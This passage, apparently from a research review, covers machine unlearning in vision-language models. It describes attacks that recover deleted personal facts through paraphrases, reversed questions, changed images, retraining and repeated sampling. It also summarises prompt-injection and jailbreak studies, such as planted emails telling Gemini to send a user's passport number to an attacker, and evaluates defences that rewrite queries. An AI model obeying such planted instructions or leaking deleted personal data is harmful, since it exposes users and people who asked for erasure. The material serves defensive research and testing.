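| SLUG | 95.7 / 21.3 | 74.7 / 49.0 | 11.3 / 95.0 |
| MMUnlearner | 100 / 86.9 | 100 / 91.4 | 59.0 / 99.3 |
| HFRU | 99.7 / 99.1 | 99.7 / 99.6 | 96.0 / 99.4 |

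SLUG changes a single layer with one gradient step. It scored 95.7% on the original question, but the model also stopped naming most of the people it was supposed to keep. When given the paraphrased question, the model again named people from both groups. SLUG seems to have suppressed naming people in general at least as much as knowledge of the three faces. The model's average score on four general benchmarks also fell from 59.9 to 26.3.

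A paraphrase can also make a deletion look better than it is. RMU's forgetting rose from 54% to 98% with the new wording, but the model then named almost nobody. The model ruined by gradient ascent, described earlier, gets a perfect forgetting score under all three questions. Interpreting a forgetting score requires a retention score for the same wording, because a model can work under one wording and fail under another.

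MMUnlearner is more convincing. It restricts gradient ascent to weights that matter more for the target faces than for other knowledge. With this method, the model forgot all three people under both open questions and still named most of the others. But under the yes/no question, it confirmed the right name for 41% of the forgotten people's photographs.

That 41% is hard to interpret, however, because the test gives the model only correct names, so a model that says yes to everything would appear to recognise everyone. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to all 480 questions about whether two pieces of evidence belonged to the same person, before it had learned anything about those people. Asking Lin and colleagues' models about wrong names as well would have shown whether they still recognised the faces or agreed with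 nearly anything. Without that check, SLUG's 11.3% could mean either.

The model trained with HFRU answered yes for 99.4% of the photographs it should recognise and only 4% of those it should not, so the result can't come from a habit of agreeing or from a broken model. HFRU retrains the vision encoder instead of the language model. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two stages. The first takes a caption from the original model, swaps the target word for another, such as "rabbit" for "dog", and trains the encoder on the false caption. The second rewards the model for describing the picture sensibly without naming the target. If the encoder no longer produces the vectors that identify a face, rewording the question is much less likely to reveal whose face it is.

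These are good results, but they cover only three people and one paraphrase, and the group that ran the comparison also developed HFRU. The team used about 400 photographs per person for unlearning, compared with five per subject in GEMMU. This may partly explain why some methods carried over so well to new photographs.

### Background clues and retraining

Lin and colleagues also put a sentence of background before the question, such as a remark about the person's profession. With this added, SLUG's forgetting fell from 95.7% to 67.3% and RMU's from 54.0% to 20.7%, while MMUnlearner and HFRU barely changed. The background also helped the original model, whose rate of failing to name the three people fell from 22.7% to 10.3%. The models therefore recovered some of the names because the question was easier, and the same may be true of the prefaces in UnLOK-VQA that name the topic.

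Forgetting that survives new wordings can still disappear when an attacker changes the weights. After further training on 1% of the forgotten people's photographs, SLUG's forgetting on the original question fell to 13%. HFRU's was still 84.3%, but its forgetting on the yes/no question dropped from 96% to 38.7%. After training on 25% of the photographs, HFRU named the three people almost every time. This attack is much harder than rewording a question because it requires access to the weights and suitable photographs paired with the original model's answers.

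### From pictures to text and back

Someone may request a deletion using only a name or only a photograph, but later users can ask about the subject using either. Liu and colleagues built the UNLINK-VL benchmark to test unlearning in these cases. They chose 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that two model families could recognise from both a name and a picture. For each subject, they used one image for unlearning and a different one for testing.

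They unlearned the same facts either from text passages or from passages paired with images, then tested with text alone and with images. The table shows the share of questions that Qwen3-VL-8B still answered correctly after NPO changed all its weights. NPO removed more of the facts than the other three methods they tried.

| Unlearned from | Tested with | Direct questions | Reworded questions | Two-step questions |
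|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Images | 82.6 | 79.4 | 66.9 |
| Nothing | Text | 85.1 | 82.0 | 69.7 |
| Images | Images | 45.2 | 53.8 | 50.7 |
| Images | Text | 62.9 | 66.3 | 57.8 |
| Text | Text | 49.8 | 55.6 | 53.1 |
| Text | Images | 71.0 | 69.4 | 61.8 |

Unlearning from images lowered accuracy on direct image questions by 45% of its original level, but by only 32% on reworded ones. The other methods showed a similar pattern when both unlearning and testing used images. In all eight combinations of method and training style, the relative reduction on reworded questions was 71% to 78% of the reduction on direct ones. About three-quarters of the forgetting therefore survived rewording by GPT-4o. A defence that rephrases during unlearning would have to recover the remaining quarter.

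A two-step question combines two facts, such as a person's birthplace and the state it is in. Its answer differs from that of the direct question, so it isn't a rephrasing, but it can show whether the model still uses the deleted fact. Accuracy on these questions fell by only 24% of its original level, about half the reduction on direct questions. The model may be able to answer some of them without the deleted fact, since it is possible to know someone's home state without knowing the town.

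Forgetting carried over better from images to text than from text to images. Liu and colleagues compared the relative reduction when unlearning and testing used different kinds of input with the reduction when both used the same kind. On average, the reduction was 12.2 points smaller when they unlearned from images and tested in text, and 21.2 points smaller in the other direction. In one case, a model that had unlearned from text answered that it did not know exactly where Taylor Swift was born when the question named her, but answered "West Reading" when the question came with her picture instead.

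Balaji and colleagues' refusal training showed the opposite asymmetry, and in UnLOK-VQA changed questions gave the broader protection, but both results come from LLaVA. Still, UNLINK-VL suggests that even if a developer prepares many wordings of a text question about a person, a photograph of that person may easily get the model to reveal what it was meant to forget.

The larger problem is that none of these deletions was very thorough. Even with the best setting, the model still answered 45.2% of direct questions, while its accuracy on related facts that it should keep fell from 80.8% to 66.1%. LoRA did less damage but also removed less. With LoRA, forgetting was slightly weaker on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL than on the 8-billion-parameter version, which doesn't support the idea that larger models are easier to protect.

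### Recovering a person from other clues

Asking about a fact from a different direction can also reveal knowledge that unlearning missed. Sun and colleagues created 60 fictitious people, each with faces, fingerprints, documents and relationships, and fine-tuned six models on them. They then made the models unlearn some of these people using direct questions, such as what someone's ID number is. They tested the models with the same direct questions, and also asked who a document belonged to, whether two items came from the same person, and who was related to whom.

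These results are for a version of MMUnlearner that changes only the language model. The team deleted knowledge of five people at once. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Qwen3-VL model | Facts about the person | Identity from a clue | Reconstruction from relationships | Facts about people to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4B** | | | | |
| Never taught the profiles | 10.5 | 20.9 | 24.4 | 9.5 |
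| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 100 |
| After unlearning | 44.8 | 49.1 | 75.6 | 93.7 |
| **8B** | | | | |
| Never taught the profiles | 8.1 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 7.7 |
| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 100 |
| After unlearning | 14.3 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 64.0 |

The 4B model's direct recall fell by more than half, but it could still work out relationships as well as before. The 8B model correctly answered 15 of the 45 reconstruction questions (33.3%), but a model that had never seen the profiles answered 13, so nearly all of the apparent leak is guesswork. The deletion was fairly thorough, but it also removed more than a third of the facts about people the model was supposed to remember.

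Reversing a question made a large difference to what the models revealed. Sun and colleagues tested pairs that the original models could answer both ways, such as a person and their ID number. After unlearning, the 8B model gave the detail in 4% of cases when asked about the person, but identified the person in 60% of cases when given the detail. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, so a developer can't know in advance which direction needs more protection. Ordinary paraphrases of "What is Anna Schmidt's ID number?" would never include "Whose ID number is this?", because the two questions have different answers.

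Hiding the name on a document also did little to prevent identification. Among questions that the models could answer before unlearning, the versions of MMUnlearner still identified the owner 53.9% of the time from direct clues and 51.9% of the time from indirect ones, such as documents with the name masked. The layout and other details were apparently enough to identify the owner without the name.

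Details shared by many people were also recovered more often than unique ones. Across the MMUnlearner runs, at least one route recovered a person's gender every time and their medication 98.7% of the time, but their ID number only 30.7% of the time. Forty-one of the 60 people had "None" as their medication, so that answer was easy to guess.

Sun and colleagues also report that reducing one risk can increase another. In the 2B model, direct recall fell, but the rate at which the model confirmed that two items belonged to a forgotten person rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 92.5%. However, the correct answer was always yes, and the rate also rose for people the model was meant to remember, from 34.1% to between 54.3% and 74.3%. A greater tendency to answer yes would explain both increases. This explanation fits the 8B model less well, because its confirmations rose for forgotten people and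 fell for the others, but the rise was only five questions out of 40.

Deleting five people usually left more knowledge behind than deleting one, which matters because Patil and colleagues removed only one answer at a time from LLaVA. The 4B model still identified deleted people from a clue 9.1% of the time after one deletion and 49.1% after five. However, the single deletion also did more harm, as the model kept only 68.6% of the facts about other people, compared with 93.7% after five deletions. Some of the difference probably comes from the strength of the edit, not the number of people.

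### Persuasive wordings and repeated attempts

Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning*, tried to avoid both weak deletion and damage to the model. Their method, FPD, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and switches off the strongest activations that a name or image triggers just before the down-projection in each layer. The copy's answers then contain less private information, and the developer trains the working model to imitate them.

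They tested FPD on Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B with facts about invented people, using reworded questions throughout. After they deleted 10% of the people from Qwen, the model still gave private facts for 9.1% of image questions and 7.2% of text questions. It kept 73.3% of the other facts on image questions and 56.8% on text questions, down from more than 80% before unlearning.

They also tried three attacks on Gemma after it had unlearned 5% of the people. One used wordings designed to elicit an answer, another put the question in the picture, and the third sampled five answers to each original question. Of the methods in the table, UNDIAL trains the model on a version of its own output with the private answer made less likely, and refusal training teaches it to say it doesn't know. All figures are percentages.

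| Gemma4-E4B | Forgotten facts, image / text | Kept facts, image / text | Coaxing wordings | Question in the picture | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 84.3 / 79.0 | 83.1 / 80.8 | 79.4 | 29.4 | 85.4 |
| UNDIAL | 34.0 / 40.0 | 76.5 / 74.4 | 37.3 | 18.3 | 55.9 |
| Refusal training | 4.0 / 1.3 | 43.9 / 51.2 | 12.4 | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| FPD | 6.3 / 7.3 | 57.8 / 63.3 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 16.0 |

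The coaxing wordings were hardly more effective than ordinary reworded questions against FPD or UNDIAL. They were much more effective against refusal training, where the average success rate rose from about 3% to 12.4%. A model trained to refuse may still contain the answer, and a different style of question can get past the refusal.

The original model answered only 29.4% of the questions that were moved into the picture, possibly because it had trouble reading them, and this low baseline makes the attack look like the weakest. FPD cut that figure by a relative 69%, compared with 90% for the coaxing wordings, so a model that reads pictures better might leak more.

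Gu and colleagues also checked whether the answers still made sense, and found another broken model. The one trained with gradient difference forgot almost everything, but its answers scored 0.4 out of 10 for coherence. The problem with refusal training was subtler. In one example, the model declined to say what clothes a person was wearing. FPD answered that question correctly and replaced the person's profession, quantum research analyst, with "Wildlife Conservationist". This hides the real profession, but a confident false statement about a real person could cause other problems.

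With FPD, 7% of individual answers leaked the deleted fact, and five attempts exposed it for 16% of questions. If every question had the same 7% chance of leaking on each attempt, five attempts would expose about 30% of them. The actual share is lower, which suggests that the leaks are concentrated in a minority of facts, which the deletion barely affected.

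## Rewriting the query at inference time

Inference-time rephrasing uses a second program to rewrite each question or picture before the unlearned model receives it. The published Input Rephrasing defence is instead applied while the knowledge is being deleted. No published study seems to have tested an inference-time rewriter on an unlearned vision-language model. The closest evidence comes from defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that the model will read.

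### What the rewriter does

Suppose an attacker sends a speckled copy of the forest photograph and puts a role-setting preface before the question about the habitat. The defence would then work in three steps:

1. A second language model paraphrases the question, which may remove the preface.
2. Another program cleans the picture, alters it or writes a caption for it. Cleaning tries to remove specks or hidden noise, while an alteration might mask part of the picture or flip it. The caption can accompany the picture or replace it.
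3. The unlearned model receives the new question and picture and answers as usual.

In *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) call this type of defence input sanitisation and distinguish it from defences that intervene inside the model or check its output. Rewriting needs no access to the weights, so a company could add it to a model it rents. But rewriting doesn't remove any knowledge from the model, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classes inference-time methods in general as behavioural suppression. In the setup described here, the rewriter would be a second layer of protection after unlearning.

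### Paraphrasing against hidden instructions

The most encouraging results come from Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The team planted emails containing instructions for Gemini 1.5 to send the attacker a user's passport number. As a defence, another language model paraphrased each email before Gemini read it. The team wrote the instructions with three automated methods, tested each version on 500 prompts and reported the success rate of the most successful version. The table gives these rates in percent.

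| Attack method | Flash, no defence | Flash, paraphrased | Pro, no defence | Pro, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 84.4 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.8 |
| Actor Critic | 97.6 | 1.0 | 98.2 | 0.0 |
| TAP | 82.4 | 40.0 | 87.8 | 36.4 |

Shi and colleagues write that paraphrasing brought success close to zero for all the attacks, but in their results TAP still succeeded more than a third of the time. Beam Search relies on strings of random tokens, which a paraphrase is unlikely to reproduce. Actor Critic and TAP both write in natural language, but paraphrasing stopped almost all Actor Critic attacks and less than 60% of TAP attacks. An attack in ordinary words can therefore fail after a paraphrase, perhaps because it depends on a particular phrasing.

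None of these attacks had been adapted to get past the paraphraser. In other tests, the same team found that small changes to an attack can defeat defences that appear effective against fixed attacks. They also warn that results on Gemini 1.5 often contradicted those on Gemini 2.0.

Paraphrasing did not measurably harm Gemini's summaries of harmless emails. The average quality score rose slightly, from 0.287 to 0.305 on Flash and from 0.297 to 0.316 on Pro. However, Shi and colleagues caution that paraphrasing could lose information from complicated or detailed prompts, which their emails may not have represented. A question about a small detail in a photograph could easily lose information this way.

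They don't give the delay in seconds, but they explain that it is hard to avoid because a paraphraser has to finish before the main model can start. A classifier that looks for attacks, by contrast, can run at the same time as the main model, and the developer can discard the answer if the classifier detects an attack.

Results were weaker in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against models that carry out computer tasks. The researchers wrote the hidden instructions by hand, such as one to give every user full permissions on a project's files. In one defence, each of five models rewrote the text it encountered as neutral, factual information before acting on it. This lowered the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 41.9% on tasks chosen because attacks often succeeded there.

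Rewriting made the attacks more successful on two of the models, by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B. These increases may not be real, because the tests with and without the defence covered partly different tasks. Another defence in the same study did much better. It told the models to follow only the user's original request, reminded them after every step, and lowered attack success to 14.3%.

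A faithful paraphrase can preserve a plain instruction such as "give every user full permissions", so the *INFUSE* attacks are a better comparison for unlearning than Beam Search's random strings. But the rewriting in both studies was easier than rewriting a user's question, which has to remain a question. The rewriters could turn a command in an email into a neutral statement and still leave the model with a usable email.

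### Cleaning and captioning pictures

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BlueSuffix*, tested rewriting of both text and images against jailbreaks. Their defence has three parts:

- A diffusion model adds noise to the picture and then removes it step by step, which tends to take out an attacker's hidden pattern as well.
- GPT-4o rewrites the text in more detail while keeping its meaning.
- A small language model adds a hint at the end of the text to help the main model recognise a harmful request.

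On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an attack that changes both image and text succeeded 61.0% of the time without the defence and 4.7% of the time with the full defence. When the attacker knew how the defence worked and optimised the attack against it, the success rate rose only to 5.6%. Cleaning the image alone reduced the original attack's success rate only to 32.5%, and made almost no difference to two attacks that changed only the text.

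Much of the benefit seems to have come from the added hint. The text rewriter worked better with the hint than with image cleaning. Rewriting the text without the hint sometimes made a jailbreak stronger, even with image cleaning.

The hint is also the hardest part to reuse for unlearning. Zhao and colleagues trained the small model by rewarding it when the main model gave a harmless response. The question "What kind of habitat is shown?" and the answer "forest" are both harmless, so that training doesn't teach the small model to write hints that suppress the answer. A developer could instead reward the small model when the main model withholds deleted answers, but that would be a new defence that needs its own tests.

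With the full defence, the share of harmless requests that LLaVA answered properly fell only slightly, from 81.6% to 78.0%. But these requests came from a text-only collection, and the researchers paired each one with a harmless picture. LLaVA probably didn't need most of the pictures to answer, so the test provides little evidence of how cleaning affects its answers to questions about visual details.

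*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of changing the input to LLaVA-1.5. In the caption method, the model first describes the picture in light of the user's question, then uses the description as a hint when it answers. A second version removes the picture before the model answers. In another method, the model states the intention behind the question before answering. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

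| Change to the input | Harmful requests refused (%) | General ability score | Seconds per harmless query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 29.1 | 3.56 |
| Caption added | 9 | 27.9 | 4.88 |
| Caption replaces picture | 16 | 26.4 | 4.80 |
| Intention stated first | 7 | 28.0 | 4.30 |
| Part of picture masked | 7 | 26.8 | 3.62 |
| Picture flipped vertically | 5 | not reported | 4.15 |

The harmful requests in this test have their key words printed at the bottom of the picture. Replacing the picture with a caption worked best, but the model still refused only 16% of the requests. Masking and flipping made almost no difference to refusals. Captioning also made the model take about 35% longer to answer harmless queries and lowered its general ability by 2.7 points. The timings come from only 50 harmless queries and one model, so they are a rough guide to the delay.

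Captions sometimes made the model less safe. In a separate test, adding a caption cut the 7B model's refusals of persuasively worded harmful requests from 62% to 8%, and the 13B model's from 77% to 62%. These percentages fit a sample of only 13 requests, in which case the 7B model would have gone from eight refusals to one.

These figures also measure refusals rather than leakage. Long and colleagues counted a refusal when the response contained a phrase such as "I am sorry", but an unlearned model can avoid revealing a fact by giving a wrong answer instead.

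### Why an extraction question can survive

Rewriting works well against attacks that depend on a fragile feature, such as a nonsense string or a faint pattern in an image. But a question that extracts a deleted fact may be an ordinary sentence, and a good paraphrase still asks for the same fact. *Cascade* (2026) has a text-only test that asks for each fact with five types of question, including indirect questions and questions that supply a partial clue. A rewriter could turn one type into another without making the request any safer.

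The rewriter is also unlikely to block the question by refusing to paraphrase it. Shi and colleagues point out that a paraphrasing model may refuse an obviously dangerous request, which acts as an extra filter. The rewriter has no obvious reason to refuse a question about a habitat or someone's birthplace.

A rewriter can still help if it changes the question to a wording for which the deletion works. Suppose the deleted wording reveals the answer 5% of the time and every other wording reveals it 35% of the time. If a share $r$ of the questions reach the model in the deleted wording, the leakage is

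$$L = 0.05\,r + 0.35\,(1-r)$$

These numbers are invented, but they show that the same idea can help or do harm:

| Rewriter | Question the user types | Share reaching the model in the deleted wording | Leakage without rewriter | Leakage with rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually restores the deleted wording | A reworded question | 70% | 35% | 14% |
| Usually changes the deleted wording | The original question | 10% | 5% | 32% |

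An ordinary paraphraser is probably more like the rewriter in the second row, because it changes the wording without access to the wording the developer used for the deletion. It could therefore expose the answer to people who asked the original question and weren't trying to get around the deletion. Deletion-time rephrasing, if it works, would reduce this problem by bringing the leakage for other wordings closer to 5%.

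Even the helpful rewriter gives weaker protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 14% chance of revealing the answer, five attempts will reveal it at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.86^5 \approx 0.53$$

The rewriter still helps, because without it each attempt would have a 35% chance of success, and at least one of five would succeed about 88% of the time. The developer could make the rewriter always give the same output for the same question, but an attacker could get round this by changing a word each time.

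The rewriter would probably need a list of deleted questions to match against each incoming one to restore the deleted wording 70% of the time. But a program that can recognise a deleted question could simply block it instead of rewriting it. The list would also be sensitive, since it might name people who had asked for their information to be removed.

Restoring the original picture is harder still. Cleaning a speckled photograph could bring it close to the one used for the deletion, but a newly generated forest scene would still be a different image after cleaning. UnLOK-VQA's hard images would therefore probably get past this defense, and so would another photograph of the same person.

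Cleaning is better suited to an attack called SUA, which Chen and colleagues include in their framework for testing unlearned models. SUA learns one small pixel change from a set of pictures, and the researchers then apply it to others. Cleaning might remove that change, but the attack's formula already includes a denoiser, so the change may survive.

Captions carry a different risk, because a captioning model that still knows the deleted fact may put the answer in the description, for example by writing "riders in a forest". The unlearned model then only has to repeat it. Using the unlearned model to write the caption would reduce this risk, but the deletion may not cover requests for a description.

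A caption that names a person or landmark also turns an image question into a text question. This could undo much of the protection, because some unlearning methods, such as RMU on the GEMMU benchmark, removed answers about photographs but left most of the same facts available in text. A caption without names would be safer, but the model would have trouble answering legitimate questions about other people and places.

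An attacker can also move the question into the picture. For image questions, Gu and colleagues put the original photograph and the written question on one canvas. A text-only rewriter would then have nothing useful to change, and cleaning the image would probably leave the words readable. A captioner might help, because Long and colleagues prompt theirs to include any visible text. The developer would have to run the text rewriter after the captioner, which adds another delay.

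Anyone who holds the weights can skip all of these steps, or retrain the unlearned model as Lin and colleagues did.

### Recognising a topic without rewriting the question

Some inference-time methods change the model's internal activations instead of the user's words. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes one for text-only models, called GUARD-IT. It uses a small, separate language model to check whether a question is close to a forgotten topic and, if so, steers the main model away from that topic. GUARD-IT never changes the main model's weights, so it replaces ordinary unlearning instead of adding to it.

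The developer uses the encoder in advance to turn each text in the forget set into a vector and group similar texts together. The developer then runs the forget set and the retain set through the main model and records the average internal state at one early layer for each group and for the retain set.

When a question arrives, the encoder compares it with the centre of each group. If the similarity to any of them is at least 0.55, on a scale where identical vectors score 1, the gate opens. GUARD-IT takes the average state $p$ for the matching groups and removes the part it shares with the retain-set average $k$:

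$$v = p - \frac{p \cdot k}{\|k\|^2}\,k$$

It then turns the model's current state $h$ away from what is left:

$$h' = (h - \alpha \hat{v})\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h - \alpha \hat{v}\|}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is $v$ rescaled to the typical size of the model's internal states, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The fraction restores the original length of $h$, so only its direction changes. If the gate stays closed, the model runs as normal.

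Rewording the questions had almost no effect on this method. On Llama-3.2-1B, with 1% of TOFU's fictional authors to be forgotten, the original and paraphrased questions gave identical curves for forgetting, general ability and fluency. Turani and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, whose training places texts with similar meanings close together.

But a gate that only matched words worked about as well as the encoder. That suggests the gate mainly recognises topics and names, which an ordinary paraphrase usually keeps. A question that avoids the author's name might be harder to catch. With a vision-language model, an attacker could show a photograph and ask about "this person", leaving a text-only gate with little to match.

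The gate also misses some questions that haven't been paraphrased. In a test where 5% of the authors were to be forgotten, it opened for 86% of the questions about them. The other 14% went to the original model, which still had all its knowledge. When the researchers put each question inside one of seven jailbreak templates, such as a claim to be the system administrator, the gate opened for only 74%. It opened for 1% of unrelated questions.

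The model can also reveal the answer when the gate is open. Across the jailbreak questions, the score for overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.63 without the gate and 0.37 with it. In one example from the smaller forget set, the 8-billion-parameter Llama still correctly output that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The 3-billion-parameter model gave the wrong job for each parent, and the 1-billion-parameter model's answer included no jobs.

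General ability scores stayed within 0.01 of the original on all three Llama models. Turani and colleagues describe the delay as negligible, since each query needs only one short encoding, a comparison and, if the gate opens, a change at one layer. This is probably much faster than having a second language model write a paraphrase.

The same study gives some indirect evidence about changing the input. It compares GUARD-IT with three methods that leave the main model's weights and internal layers alone:

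- ECO uses a classifier to find questions about forgotten content and corrupts the vectors that represent their words.
- In-context unlearning adds altered versions of the forget examples to the prompt.
- The third method edits an outside store of text that the model consults.

The study scores forgetting from 0 to 1, based mainly on the probability the model still gives to answers it should have forgotten. ECO scored between 0.08 and 0.26, and the other two methods scored no more than 0.09. GUARD-IT scored between 0.53 and 0.68, close to the scores of models trained without the forgotten authors. ECO is probably the closest of the three to a query rewriter, so its low scores are discouraging. But the tested models still had all their knowledge, so a rewriter in front of an unlearned model might do better.

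*MLLMEraser* (2025) applies steering to vision-language models. The main difficulty is finding a direction that represents forgetting. Ideally, the developer would compare a model without the information to one that still has it, but producing the first model would require the compute-intensive retraining that the method is meant to avoid. MLLMEraser therefore constructs the direction without an unlearned model and adapts the steering to each input.

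Cross-modal attention guided unlearning (CAGUL) works on the image tokens instead. It leaves the vision-language model's weights fixed and uses external modules to add unlearning information to image tokens that matter little for the question. Neither method needs to paraphrase the question, so neither can replace a wording that keeps the unlearned knowledge hidden with one that reveals it. But both have to work on new photographs of a protected person as well as new wordings.

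All three methods depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the original model with its knowledge intact. An attacker who bypassed a rewriter would still have to get past the unlearning in the weights.

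## How to test a rephrasing defence

A test of a rephrasing defence should show whether a deleted answer stays hidden under rephrasings the developer did not prepare for. Published results often can't show this because the attack resembles the defence or the scoring misses leaks. Most checks apply whether the developer adds rephrasings during deletion, as in the published Input Rephrasing defence, or rewrites each query at inference time.

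### Crossing defences with attacks

The basic experiment for deletion-time rephrasing tests each kind of rephrasing that the developer adds during deletion (rows) against each kind that the attacker uses (columns). UnLOK-VQA has three kinds of reworded question, and Patil and colleagues published results for the first two rows below. The figures are attack success rates in percent, with 20 candidates per answer.

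| Added during deletion | Attack with neutral prefix | Attack with paraphrase | Attack with role-setting preface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.3 | 36.7 | 46.3 |
| Neutral prefix | 11.2 (same kind) | 18.6 | 26.2 |
| Paraphrase | no result | no result (same kind) | no result |
| Role-setting preface | no result | no result | no result (same kind) |

In the diagonal cells, the attacker and the developer use the same kind of rephrasing. A model can do well there by learning to withhold the answer whenever a familiar feature appears, such as a sentence about a blog post. Only the six off-diagonal cells measure transfer to other kinds of question, and four of them are empty, so nobody can yet tell from this grid whether a neutral prefix is a better choice for the defence than a paraphrase.

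Each result needs comparing with the top of its own column, because some attacks are stronger than others whatever the model. Filling in a row takes about 500 separate deletions, because the team deleted one answer at a time. Adding a column only requires asking existing models new questions. Adding the three kinds of changed image would make a grid of 36 cells, not counting attacks that change both the image and the question.

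On the diagonal, an attacker might reuse the developer's exact questions or write new ones of the same kind, and a good test reports the two separately. Singh and colleagues separated the two kinds of question by using one model to write the training paraphrases and three others to write the test paraphrases. All four models received the same instructions, though, so their questions may still be similar in style.

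Accidental duplicates can spoil this separation. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* reports that MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark about images, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split puts copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set. The developer would then train the model on the answers it is supposed to forget. The equivalent mistake in a rephrasing test is to reuse a paraphrase from the deletion as an attack.

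Tuning can also leak information. Chen and colleagues choose the version of each model that scores best on forgetting and general ability, then report its scores on the same data. They acknowledge that the results may be optimistic. Their forgetting score also averages the forget set with held-out questions about the same targets, so good results on the first can hide poor transfer to the second. A developer could avoid both problems by holding back one kind of rephrasing until all the settings are final, then reporting its results in a separate column.

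A developer who uses inference-time rephrasing needs to test the rewriter and the deletion together. Four versions of the system are enough to separate their effects: a plain deletion, a deletion with added rephrasings, a plain deletion behind a rewriter, and a deletion with both the added rephrasings and the rewriter. The attacker's questions should be the same for all four.

### Average leakage and the worst paraphrase

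Suppose an attacker asks for a fact in four ways and gets it once. The average leakage is 25%, but the worst-case leakage is 100%, because the attacker now has the answer.

Reporting the worst-case score alongside the average can also distinguish models that have the same average. If each of 100 facts leaks under exactly one of its four wordings, the average is 25% and the worst case is 100%. If 25 facts leak under every wording and the other 75 never leak, both scores are 25%. The second model protects three-quarters of the people whose data it was meant to forget, while the first protects none of them.

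Singh and colleagues argue that forgetting should be measured by the worst case, since a person with a legal right to erasure wants the information to be unrecoverable. They ask about each fact in 15 paraphrases, then repeat each paraphrase with three unrelated questions and answers in front of it. They count a fact as forgotten only if every answer is wrong. On models that had unlearned from the original questions alone, this raised measured leakage by up to 43 percentage points compared with asking once.

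Some of that increase comes from asking more often. The same procedure raised the original model's score by 31 points, although that model had unlearned nothing. A worst-case score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of wordings and the original model's score under the same wordings. Adding fill-in-the-blank questions and hints raised the worst-case score by one point for one method and left it unchanged for the others, so adding more formats may not help much.

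*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) uses this protocol to compare ways of unlearning text. Its method learns which words in an answer carry the information to be forgotten, while another method, FUNDIAL, concentrates on nouns. The two almost tied on an automatic score that takes less compute, at 0.717 and 0.712, so a developer relying on that score would have had little reason to prefer either. When a language model judged the answers to paraphrased questions, the paper's method reduced worst-case leakage by 84.4% and FUNDIAL reduced it by 40.9%.

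The team also combines forgetting and retention into one score by subtracting the relative loss on retained questions from the relative reduction in leakage. This score can hide other damage. JensUn, Singh and colleagues' method, came second on one model with a combined score of 88.3, but its answers to ordinary requests had a win rate of only 11% against the original model's, where 50% would mean equal quality. Its win rate on another benchmark was 46.5%, so the settings used in the first run may have caused the 11% result.

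### Marking the answers

A paraphrase test also depends on how the evaluator recognises a correct answer. Many unlearning benchmarks use ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris." The correct answer "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17, but the wrong answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83. They use a language model as the judge instead, after checking its verdicts on 360 answers with six people.

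UnLOK-VQA avoids this problem by using one-word answers, but a strict word match can still miss leaks. If the deleted answer is "forest" and the model says "woods", a strict match would count the attack as failed even though the attacker has learned much the same thing.

A scoring rule that is too lenient is just as bad. *Validity-Gated Evaluation* reports a check on a scorer that accepted a multiple-choice answer if the right letter appeared anywhere in it. When the prompt left out the options, a model scored 87% with the correct answer key and 84% with a deliberately wrong one. A developer can run the same check on a rephrasing test by counting how often a plausible wrong answer appears among the attacker's candidates.

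### How many attempts the attacker gets

If each attempt independently reveals an answer with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $B$ attempts reveals it is

$$1-(1-p)^B$$

This grows quickly with the budget:

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% |

The formula applies to a single fact and can give the wrong result when used with an average over many facts. If 5% of the facts leak on every attempt and the others never do, the average chance per attempt is 5%, but 20 attempts still expose only 5% of the facts. A developer has to sample repeatedly for each fact to find out whether the leaks are concentrated in a few facts or spread across many.

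Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this kind of leakage in text-only models. Most benchmarks make the model choose its most probable next word every time, so it always gives the same answer to a question. Deployed models usually sample from several possible words. They found that almost all existing unlearning methods leaked more as the number of sampled answers grew. The methods' ranking mostly stayed the same, so a few samples per question may be enough to choose between two defences, but not to decide whether either is safe.

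They also give an efficient way to estimate leakage at different budgets. The evaluator draws $n$ answers to a question, where $n$ is larger than the budget $B$, and counts the $c$ answers that leak the fact. The estimated probability of at least one leak within the budget is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{B}}{\binom{n}{B}}$$

where $\binom{n}{B}$ is the number of ways to choose $B$ answers from $n$. With 10 leaks in 200 answers and a budget of 20, the estimate is about 66%. This uses all 200 answers, so it varies less from run to run than drawing a single batch of 20. The same answers also give estimates for any smaller budget.

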